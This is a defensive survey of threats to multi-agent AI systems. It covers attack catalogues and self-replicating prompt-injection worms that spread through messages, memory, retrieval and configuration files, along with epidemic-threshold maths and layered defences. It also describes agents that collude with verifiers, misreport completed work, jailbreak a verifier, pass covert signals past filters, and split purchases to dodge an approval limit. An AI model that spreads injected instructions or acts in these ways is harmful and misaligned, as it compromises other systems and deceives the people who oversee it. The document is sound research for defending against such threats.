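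### Catalogues of attacks, and safety as a separate category

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, builds its ATLAS catalogue from documented attacks on AI systems. Version 5.4.0 contains 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to the software vendor Augment Code. Defenders have reason to take the entries seriously because they come from real cases. But a catalogue of attacks can't include harm that has no attacker, such as a market crash caused by honest traders.

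The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* rates coverage of multi-agent systems and tools as "No" for ATLAS, "Partial" for OWASP and "Yes" for Cisco's own framework. Cisco also gives itself a "Yes" in the other six rows, so the table is weak evidence about the other frameworks. The ATLAS rating may also be out of date, since Augment Code reports that version 5.4.0 expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents.

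Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems, published in 2025, separates security failures from safety failures, which gives a team a place to record harm that nobody intended. But a team could assess both categories by examining one agent at a time, so the division doesn't by itself reveal what a group of agents will do.

Cisco has tried to combine security and safety, but its taxonomies can miss harm that arises from interaction between agents. The security taxonomy consists of 19 objectives, defined as attackers' goals, and the techniques that serve them. The safety taxonomy consists of 25 categories of harmful content. If two algorithms react to each other and petrol prices end up high as a result, those prices are neither an attacker's goal nor harmful content. Only Cisco's general definition of AI safety, which includes behaving reliably and fairly, is broad enough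 to cover them.

### Seventeen proposed additions to OWASP's guide

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes 17 further classes of threat. It lists ten as missing from the guide and seven as partly covered. Most of its examples involve a planner that divides a goal into tasks, an executor that carries them out, and a verifier that checks the results. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the paper's descriptions.

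| Threat class | What happens | Covered by the guide? | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | A planner gives vague subgoals, and an executor attempts invalid actions | No | No |
| Metric overfitting | Agents produce what scores well without doing the task | No | No |
| Unsafe delegation escalation | An agent inherits powers that nobody meant it to have | No | No |
| Evaluation framework failures | Vague or outdated tests reward bad behaviour | No | No |
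| Delegation pressure exploits | A planner overrides a verifier's objections | No | No |
| Affective prompt framing | An agent's confident or emotional language sways another agent | No | No |
| Emergent covert coordination | Agents develop signals that get past a filter | No | No |
| Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | Attackers split a forbidden task between different agents | No | Yes |
| Context distortion from security monitoring | A filter removes details that an agent needed | No | No |
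| Multi-agent context confusion | An agent mixes up messages from agents with different roles | No | No |
| Goal drift in delegated chains | A task changes as agents pass it along | Partly | No |
| Hallucinated inference | One agent's falsehood spreads to others | Partly | No |
| Emergent collusion | Agents approve one another's work for mutual gain | Partly | No |
| Trust misuse between legitimate agents | An uncompromised agent misleads another to serve its own goal | Partly | No |
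| Multi-agent backdoors | Functions hidden in a model let its copies coordinate | Partly | Yes |
| Emergent insider threats | Agents attack one another because their objectives conflict | Partly | No |
| AI supply chain social engineering | AI-generated messages manipulate the people who maintain software | Partly | Yes |

Only three of the 17 classes need an attacker, whereas 15 of the 17 threats in OWASP's older list do. An attacker could still exploit many of the other 14 classes, for example by writing the confident language that sways a verifier.

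Goal drift occurs when agents restate a request to one another and small changes in each restatement add up to a different goal. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight that arrives before noon. The planner asks for a cheap morning flight, a second planner searches for flights that leave in the morning, and the executor books one that lands at three in the afternoon. Passing the original request down the chain would give the executor a chance to notice the mismatch.

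In emergent collusion, a verifier always accepts an executor's output because that keeps the success rate high. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt extend the class to whole teams that coordinate to raise a shared score. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of collusion than the playbook's flash crash, because the agents gain by cooperating with one another. A verifier whose score depended on finding errors would have less reason to collude.

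In trust misuse, an agent acts within its proper role but misreports what it has done. For example, an executor might overstate its success so that the verifier doesn't reverse its work. Authentication would not help, because the message does come from the executor. The verifier would have to inspect the work itself.

In emergent insider threats, agents also use attack techniques on one another. In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's example, slightly misaligned objectives lead agents to try to jailbreak a verifier, which means getting around its safeguards with crafted prompts. The reviewing model in Hammond and colleagues' experiment similarly tried to subvert its judge. A defence against jailbreaks might work here if the operator also applies it to messages from trusted agents, even though no outsider is involved.

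Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt chose the classes because they saw gaps in OWASP's guide, so naturally none is fully covered, and the tally of ten and seven does not measure how much of the problem the guide misses. Some of their judgements also look harsh. OWASP's underlying taxonomy already contained T5, on falsehoods that spread, yet they write that the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events. T7, on deceptive behaviour, overlaps with trust misuse. Four months after their paper, OWASP's Top 10 added ASI08, which covers cascading failures whatever their cause.

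Some of the classes without an attacker don't depend on a group of agents. An agent on its own can overfit a metric, and a filter can strip the context from its database query. The list also leaves out some harms that do depend on a group. The agents it describes mostly exchange messages within one organisation's workflow, so none of the 17 classes clearly fits the booking overload, the flash crash or the petrol stations.

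Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest ways to look for emergent behaviour by running the agents together. One is chaos engineering, in which testers delay or corrupt messages to see whether the group recovers. Another, NetSafe, plants misinformation in some agents and measures how far it travels through networks of different shapes. They also describe scores for how consistently agents vote together. But high agreement can indicate either good coordination or collusion, so a tester would need to know what the agents were agreeing on.

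### A score for 16 frameworks

In a broader assessment, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats in nine categories. Injection, poisoned memory and abuse of trust also appear in OWASP's lists. Five other categories cover tool use, data leaks, identity and origin, workflow design, and timing and monitoring. The ninth is non-determinism, where a system can respond differently to the same input, as the expense agent does with its receipts.

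OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also covered the design phase best, while a toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office covered development and operation best. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

Non-determinism had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Non-determinism makes test results less reliable, because a group of agents that behaves well in one run may not in the next.

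The abstract gives OWASP's result as a percentage and the category results as averages, without a formula that connects them. The scale almost certainly runs from 1 to 3, with 1 for no coverage. On a scale from 0 to 2, OWASP's 65.3% would be an average of 1.31, but the 16 frameworks together averaged at least 1.34 in eight of the nine categories, and OWASP, the highest-scoring framework, could hardly have done worse than the group. Nguyen and colleagues also call 2 the minimum average they would expect, which would be a perfect score on a scale from 0 to 2.

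The percentage is then probably the average divided by three, which would put OWASP at 1.96. On that formula, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. Subtracting the minimum before calculating the percentage gives a very different impression:

| | Average score | Divided by three | With no coverage set to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, all categories | 1.96 (implied) | 65% | 48% |
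| Data leakage, all frameworks | 1.340 | 45% | 17% |
| Non-determinism, all frameworks | 1.231 | 41% | 12% |
| A framework that covers nothing | 1 | 33% | 0% |

This formula would also help to explain a puzzling claim by Nguyen and colleagues that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. OWASP's overall coverage is 65.3%, and an average cannot exceed all of its parts, so the claim could not be true if it used the same measure. It could be true if "majority" means an average score of at least 2, halfway up the scale, which OWASP's overall average narrowly misses. Even then, OWASP's nine category scores would have to be close together, since a very low score would need another above 2 to balance it.

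The 65.3% could instead be a simple count, since 126 of 193 threats is also 65.3%, with "majority coverage" referring only to threats that a framework covers in full. OWASP does not fully cover two-thirds of the threats on either reading.

### How far to trust the 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to produce the threats. They gave it descriptions of agent systems and prompted it to "reason adversarially" about each component and to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI model. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the resulting candidates, which numbered about 1,700. The source material included a part on NVIDIA's own agent software, so the reviewer may have overlooked some of the same threats that the material omitted.

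Using a model made it feasible to examine many components in detail, but some of the threats it listed overlap. One covers several kinds of interface that hide which tools an agent uses, including inline suggestions that run tools invisibly, and another covers only those inline suggestions. A framework that misses this problem loses marks twice, so the average score depends partly on how finely the model happened to divide each problem. Other entries have little to do with groups of agents, such as malicious browser extensions that hijack keyboard shortcuts to approve an action.

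The adversarial prompt probably pushed the list towards attacks, but the list includes some accidents. In one, an agent extracts the wrong user's identifier from a conversation, and the next agent trusts it and retrieves the wrong person's account. A framework could get credit for covering the attacks in a category while missing accidents like this, and the category average would not show the difference.

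Nguyen and colleagues had not finished searching the literature for evidence on each threat when they published. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such a search would find. It reviews 66 studies and closely examines 22 that tested attacks and released code or other material for inspection. Most of the tests targeted single agents through their prompts, memory or tools, and few examined complex multi-agent systems. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected and does not prove that research is missing elsewhere. The 22 studies also cannot show how much researchers know about harm without an attacker, because a study had to test at least one attack to be included.

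## Malicious prompts that spread from agent to agent

A prompt injection can compromise agents that never read the attacker's original text. If the injected instruction makes an agent copy it into its output, the next agent to read that output receives the instruction too. Researchers call this a self-replicating prompt and compare it to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Security frameworks describe this case well because it has an attacker, compromised agents and a recognisable route. OWASP covers that route in its entries on communication between agents (T12 and ASI07).

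### How an instruction travels

A language model reads its owner's instructions and outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. To spread, an injected instruction has to enter that text, appear in the agent's output and reach another agent.

The simplest way for a malicious prompt to spread is in a message, since one agent's output is often another's input. It can also spread through memory. An agent that saves the prompt in its notes may act on it weeks later, during an unrelated task, and all the agents that share those notes can pick it up. Retrieved documents can spread prompts too. Many assistants store incoming emails or files in a searchable database and retrieve whatever seems relevant to the current task, so an infected email can go unused until a later question causes the assistant to retrieve it.

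Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated the retrieval route with Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. They built an email assistant that stored incoming messages and consulted them when drafting replies. Once an email containing the malicious prompt was stored, the assistant could retrieve it while answering someone else. The model then copied the prompt into the reply, along with personal data from other emails, and the recipient's assistant stored the reply in turn. The worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. The researchers ran it only in a laboratory, on their own software and with their own emails.

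The researchers later updated the study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the new tests used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees, and that in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. It cautions that this shows such a worm is feasible but is not evidence that one is spreading through public email.

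Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate messages. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get 150 false alarms.

### The threshold for an epidemic

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text. Their simulated agents each kept an album of recent images and chatted in random pairs. In every chat, the questioning agent chose an image from its album and showed it to the answering agent, which saved a copy. The researchers optimised one image so that agents would choose it whatever the topic and produce a harmful sentence when they saw it.

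In a simulation of about a million agents, the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. It compromised almost all of the agents before the 32nd round of chats. In a comparison test on 256 agents, ordinary text injections infected none.

Gu and colleagues also derived a condition under which such an infection persists. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture. In each round, the *N* agents form *N*/2 random pairs. A carrier that asks the question infects a clean partner with probability β, the infection rate. Each carrier loses the picture with probability γ, the recovery rate, for example because newer pictures replace it in the album.

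The chance that a pair consists of a carrier asking and a clean agent answering is *c*(1 − *c*). The *N*/2 pairs therefore produce about β*c*(1 − *c*)*N*/2 new carriers, while γ*cN* carriers recover. Dividing by *N* gives the change in the infected share per round:

change in *c* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

While the infection is rare, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so the change is about *c*(β/2 − γ). The infection grows only if this is positive, so **β must exceed 2γ**. The factor of 2 is there because a carrier can infect its partner only when it asks the question, which it does half the time.

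Above the threshold, the share settles at *c* = 1 − 2γ/β, where new infections balance recoveries. At or below the threshold, the share falls to zero.

Suppose the infection rate β is 0.8 and the recovery rate γ is 0.1, which puts β well above the threshold of 0.2. If 100 of 10,000 agents carry the picture, about 40 others catch it in the next round and 10 carriers lose it, which leaves 130. Growth slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and the share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. From then on, about 750 agents catch the picture in each round and 750 lose it. An operator could end the epidemic by raising the recovery rate to 0.4, by cutting the infection rate to 0.2, or by making smaller changes to both.

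Infections grow exponentially at first, so a larger population of agents offers little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

The model assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other and that the rates stay constant. It also describes large populations, whereas in a small group an infection can die out by chance. But the experiments support the idea that recovery matters. When the researchers cut the album from ten pictures to two, so that agents forgot the image sooner, the share of agents infected after 16 rounds fell from 78% to 54% in one setting.

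*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) reports a similar effect with text. The researchers simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. GPT-4o gave the infectious prompt an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, so agents retrieved other memories instead and the infection ended after three turns. When the researchers added text that manipulated the rating, the score rose to 10 and the prompt infected the whole town in about 5 turns with 10 agents and 11 with 50.

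Lee and Tiwari also tested defences in a chain of agents working on a user's request. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Using a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's worked until the researchers adapted their prompt to it, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. The two defences together stopped every attack, although Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated prompts might get through.

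### Worms in personal assistants

More recent experiments have moved from simulated towns to software that people use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. Their worm gets an agent to write the malicious instructions into a configuration file that the agent loads whenever it starts. The agent then carries out the instructions after each restart and passes them on to other agents in its group chats.

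The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. The success rate was highest, at 82%, when infected agents recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. Chains of infection reached up to five hops and weakened mainly because models paraphrased the instructions as they passed them on. Gu and colleagues' picture did not weaken this way because agents copied the file itself.

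OpenClaw already has a setting that stops the worm completely by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. But Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found none with the critical controls switched on.

Malicious prompts can spread between agents that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes assistants with private memories and no channel between them, whose users exchange files. One user's assistant reads an infected report and saves the malicious instruction in it to memory. It later includes the instruction in a handover document, which a colleague's assistant reads. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the attack reached 60–80% of the agents, in chains of up to eight hops.

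In the main experiments, infected assistants sent their documents to an outside service that the attacker controlled. The service inserted a fresh copy of the prompt, which prevented the gradual decay that Zhang and colleagues observed. An operator who blocks connections to unapproved sites would disable this version. Signing messages between agents would not help, because the assistants don't send each other any.

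*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks through the files that agents keep and reload, again without human action. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) instead uses a language model to devise a new attack for each computer it reaches, so the model is the attacker's tool rather than the victim.

Standard tests have not kept up with attacks that are stored in an agent's memory and take effect later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across several sessions. A defence could therefore score well on existing benchmarks without being tested against a worm like the one in OpenClaw.

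### Four defences on one system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how well several defences work together. They built a system of six agents that analyses financial filings: a coordinator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 attack routes with 50 malicious inputs each, and counted how often an agent acted outside its permitted role.

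The first defence attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of contributing agents to every message. The second sanitises text at each agent's boundary by checking its format and length and scanning for hidden instructions. The third gives each agent access only to the tools its role requires, and infrastructure outside the model enforces the limit. The fourth monitors communication for unusual patterns, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

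| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4 routes) | Messages between agents (4 routes) | Manipulated coordinator (3 routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitised boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
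| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence left at least one group of routes largely open. Scoped tools blocked every observed attempt to gain extra powers, though they look weak in the table, because even a fully compromised agent could not call a tool outside its role. Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds, and the sanitiser wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text.

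The first row averages 31.2% over the 14 routes, as reported, but the last row averages 3.2%, not the reported 4.2%.

The result for signed messages is harder to explain, since a compromised agent can validly sign a malicious message. Paul and Nandy say that signing blocks three of the four message routes. The fourth, in which an agent sends so much text that the recipient loses track of its original instructions, succeeded 28% of the time without the defences. If signing did not affect that route, the average success rate across the four routes would be at least 7%, yet they report 2.8%. The sanitiser limits message length to prevent such flooding, but on its own it did not change the average. The case for combining defences is still plausible, but the effect of each one is uncertain.

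The study is also narrow. Paul and Nandy tested one design, using three models from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each route. They used a fixed set of inputs, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better. They cite a review in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

### What the success rate leaves out

An infection can grow even if each attempt has a low chance of success. Suppose each message from a compromised agent has a 1.2% chance of infecting its recipient, the figure in the last row of the table. An agent that sends 50 messages before someone cleans it infects 0.6 others on average, and the infection fades. If it sends 100, it infects 1.2 others on average and the infection grows, even though the agents are just as resistant as before.

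This is only an illustration, because Paul and Nandy counted agents that broke their limits, not agents that passed the instruction on. But it explains why testing agents individually cannot show how far a prompt will spread. The attacker supplies the prompt, but how fast and how far it spreads also depends on how often agents communicate, what they remember and how quickly they recover, which are properties of the group. In Lee and Tiwari's chain of agents, for instance, the attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history.

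### The four questions

| Question | First compromised agent | Spread to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker? | Yes | Yes, though the attacker may not need to act again |
| Compromised agent or broken rule? | Yes, the agent follows an injected instruction | Yes, each new carrier is compromised too |
| Harm if each agent ran alone? | Yes, it could still leak data or misuse a tool | No, the prompt would have no way to travel |
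| Control that would have stopped it? | Checks on incoming content, limited tools or a sandbox | Measures that keep each carrier from infecting more than one other agent on average |

OWASP lists most of the necessary controls, including message authentication, checks before an agent stores something in memory, and isolation of agents that misbehave. Each either makes infection less likely or speeds up recovery. But OWASP recommends them as separate measures, so a team could adopt them all without learning whether its group of agents is below the threshold. The team could find out by releasing a harmless self-copying prompt in an isolated copy of the whole system and counting how many agents each carrier infects before it recovers.

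## Errors that honest agents pass on and amplify

A false statement can spread through a group of agents much as a malicious prompt does, even if nobody planted it. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand for 105,000 units of a product instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent pays extra to rush in materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. All three act correctly on the number they received. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions of dollars. The example involves no attacker, and the agents all work for the same company towards the same goal.

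### Six ways for a group to fail

The example comes from a guide that the Gradient Institute published in July 2025 for organisations that control all of their own agents. It describes six failure modes, which Reid and colleagues offer as a starting point and not as a complete catalogue:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** agents build on another agent's mistake.
- **Communication failures:** a message loses or changes its meaning on the way.
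- **Monoculture collapse:** agents that run on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce a claim because other agents have accepted it.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent makes wrong assumptions about what the others know, want or will do.
- **Mixed-motive dynamics:** agents with separate targets work against the organisation's overall goal.

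Reid and colleagues illustrate deficient theory of mind with a retailer whose agents expect a surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent places huge orders based on current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses just as the stock arrives. Each decision makes sense alone, but neither agent considers what the other will do with the same forecast.

Mixed motives involve a conflict of interest, which can arise even between agents with the same owner. In Reid and colleagues' example, one agent tries to keep products in stock and another to hold on to cash. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into $9,999 purchases. The other five failure modes can occur even when all the agents have the same goal.

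### From a mistake to a consensus

A cascade often starts with an unexpected error, because language models have uneven abilities. The forecasting agent could analyse complex market trends but not read a simple chart, so its good record on the harder task didn't reveal this weakness. It passed the number on as fact, and the purchasing agent used it without checking whether a tenfold jump was plausible. The planning agent then received the forecast and confirmation that materials were on their way, which looked like two separate pieces of evidence even though both came from the same misread chart.

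Communication can fail even when every statement is true. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. The grid agent left out the load limit, which was obvious in its role, and the announcement agent filled the gap with an assumption from its own. A separate message field for the permitted load would have made the omission visible.

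In monoculture collapse, agents fail in the same way because their models are similar, even if they exchange no messages. Models that share training data can share blind spots. If five fraud-detection agents run on variants of one model, and that model misreads the wording of a new scam, all five will miss it. The system then reports high confidence because all its agents agree. Buying models from different suppliers helps only partly, since their training data and methods overlap.

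Conformity bias, by contrast, develops during a conversation. One agent makes a confident claim and another agrees, partly because language models tend to be too agreeable. Each agent that agrees increases the pressure on the rest, so the group can end up more certain than any member was at the start.

An operator can tell a shared blind spot from conformity by collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'. Agents with a shared blind spot will already give the same wrong answer, while agents that merely conform will start out with different answers.

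### The arithmetic of chains and votes

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a verifier catches and corrects half of the errors at each step, the success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and the whole chain succeeds about 78% of the time.

Voting can make a group more reliable than its members. Suppose three independent agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

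This gain disappears if the agents always make their errors on the same questions, because the majority is then right 90% of the time, the same as one agent. If the agents behave like a single agent on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 93.6% of the time.

Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the agents are right. If three agents each err one time in ten, their unanimous answers are wrong about once in 730 cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they always err together and so always agree. An operator who sees only that the agents agree can't tell which case applies.

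In a chain, correlation has the opposite effect and makes success more likely. If the ten steps always succeed or fail together, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. Shared weaknesses therefore cause most of their harm where agents are supposed to check one another.

### What recorded failures reveal

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures that nobody had planted. The systems they examined failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers identified 14 types of failure from recorded runs, in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The experts who labelled the runs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

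Those failure rates can't show how much harm came from interaction, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. Some of the 14 types, such as disobeying the task's specification, can also happen to an agent on its own. The ten-step calculation also applies to one agent that takes ten steps. A group adds handoffs, where one agent briefs another.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates how often handoffs go wrong, using the 1,642 runs in the published data from Cemri and colleagues' study. It had to leave out 627 of them, mostly because their logs did not show which agent was speaking. It estimates that 94.4% to 97.7% of handoffs stay on target, depending on which failures count. At those rates, the chance that ten handoffs all stay on target is 56% to 79%. The 95% in the textbook calculation is realistic for these systems, although the estimate assumes that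 handoffs fail independently.

### How the structure of a group affects errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of agents with single agents on the same tasks to find out whether groups do worse. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task set and structure, with the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks ranged from financial analysis to crafting objects in Minecraft.

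The table gives their averages, except for the fourth column, which follows from the success rates.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not applicable | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | They don't; a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
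| Centralised | Through an orchestrator that checks their work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator and with one another | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so even a group that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often. The figure of 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves more generally that if errors are independent and one uncorrected error spoils the result, *n* agents fail at most *n* times as often as one.

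Kim and colleagues instead define the amplification factor as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the agents' text. They report the ratio of failure rates separately, as roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Even that looks high for three of the four group structures, whose average success rates imply a ratio close to 1. Once they accounted for other features of the groups, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

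Their breakdown by type of error is more informative, because it shows that communication between agents can reduce one kind of error while spreading another. Agents working alone left out relevant facts established earlier at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% in centralised groups, where an orchestrator combined the agents' work. But numerical errors rose from 20.9–24.1% for single agents to 26.4% in hybrid groups, as rounding mistakes passed from agent to agent.

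Whether a group did better than a single agent depended heavily on the task. Centralised groups did 80.8% better at financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. In Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this mostly to coordination, since messages between agents use up part of a fixed shared budget and leave less for reasoning. The Minecraft result is therefore weak evidence that errors cascade.

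*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested the spread of errors more directly by putting faulty agents into groups. One method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and another inserted mistakes into its messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical groups, 10.5 points in flat groups and 23.7 points in linear chains, where each agent sees only one version of an answer. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical groups to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same subtask and can notice when one differs from the others.

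With GPT-3.5, rewriting an agent's instructions did slightly less damage than inserting mistakes into its messages. One reason is that agents told to make mistakes gradually lost track of that instruction and followed other agents' requests to correct their work. The agreeableness that leads agents to accept false claims can also help correct a faulty agent.

### A threshold for false claims

A central agent can also spread an error to everyone. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of agents and measured how many adopted it, meaning that they stated the claim or reached a conclusion that would have failed without it. In centralised groups, every agent eventually adopted the claim. In layered groups, where work passed down a chain, 92% did.

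Their model resembles the one for the infectious picture in Gu and colleagues' simulation. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. While the claim is still rare, it grows if

**βρ > δ**

The spectral radius of the network, ρ, measures how strongly messages circulate among the agents. If *n* agents all read one another's messages, ρ is *n* − 1.

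For decentralised groups, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If three agents all read one another, βρ would be 0.74, about 30 times δ. The claim would spread unless the agents became far better at rejecting it.

In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing circulates. The condition therefore predicts no sustained growth, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. A team that relied only on the threshold could miss the kind of cascade that ruined the manufacturer's production plan.

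The most worrying estimate is for δ, which was at most 0.025 in all four structures, meaning that an agent almost never dropped the false claim once it had adopted it. The picture disappeared from an agent's album as newer ones replaced it, whereas here the agents' outputs in each round became context for the next.

The researchers' defence traces each claim back through the messages and intervenes when a doubtful claim starts to spread. In at least 89% of runs, it stopped the false claim from taking hold. Because the researchers planted the false claims, their results show how errors spread but not how often agents produce them.

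### Newer evidence

Most of the 2026 studies apply Cemri and colleagues' categories to new settings and do not repeat the original tests with the latest models. *MASIF* (2026) searched 1,828 runs for failures in the intermediate steps, but 1,048 came from the earlier dataset. A language model flagged 383 such failures in 165 runs of Magentic-One, a system that used GPT-4o. When two people checked a sample of 45 runs from across the study, they found 21 more failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were spotted by both people, so such counts depend considerably on the reviewer.

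*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. In the failed runs, the most common problems were agents that ignored another agent's input and checks that wrongly approved the result. Ignoring good advice is the opposite of the failure Reid and colleagues emphasise, which is agents trusting one another too much. Simply making agents more sceptical could lead them to ignore good advice more often.

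*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two errors that nobody planted. In one forecasting case, criticism from other agents suppressed a minority view that was correct. In another, the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. The first looks like conformity bias and the second like a cascading failure, although two cases can't show how common either is.

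Agents with separate principals can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information and don't share a workspace. Two of its failure types have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. In one, nobody discovers that an agent has a capability the group needs. In the other, whether agents find the right partner depends on the wording of a request or description. Both resemble deficient theory of mind, but no single organisation could fix them by reconfiguring all the agents.

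In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. The agents spread unsafe practices to one another, and in several cases they reported that a task was complete when it was not. Such a false report could easily start a cascade of errors. But some of the researchers' interactions were deliberately hostile, so the study's overall findings don't establish how often agents disrupt one another when nobody is attacking.

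These studies test different systems on different tasks, so they can't show whether newer models pass on fewer errors. Kim and colleagues find that more capable models perform better in every structure, but that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, using one agent may often be the simplest way to avoid a cascade.

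### Telling an honest cascade from a planted one

Someone could have doctored the manufacturer's bar chart to make the agent misread it, and the orders, factory schedule and truck bookings would all look the same as they would after an accidental misreading.

*LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, links several symptoms to both errors and attacks. For example, an agent may drift from its goal because of a hallucination, a prompt injection or a poisoned memory. *Aegis* (2025) inserted errors into agents' work to produce 9,533 failed runs, and found that their content could not be clearly separated from that of natural failures. *Aegis* designed these failures to resemble natural ones, so an attacker who doesn't try to do the same may be easier to detect. Still, the result suggests that a defender can't rely on the text of a failure to identify its cause.

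A record of where each claim came from is more useful because it lets the defender trace the inflated number back to the first agent that stated it and examine what that agent had read. A hidden instruction would point to an attack, while a genuine chart that clearly showed 10,500 would point to an honest mistake. If the chart had been altered, the defender could not tell which it was until someone found out who had changed it and why.

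The defender can also run the first agent again on the original input, but one or two repeats prove little. If the agent misreads such charts 5% of the time, even ten repeats will produce no errors in about 60% of cases. A team that took error-free repeats as proof of an attacker would often be wrong.

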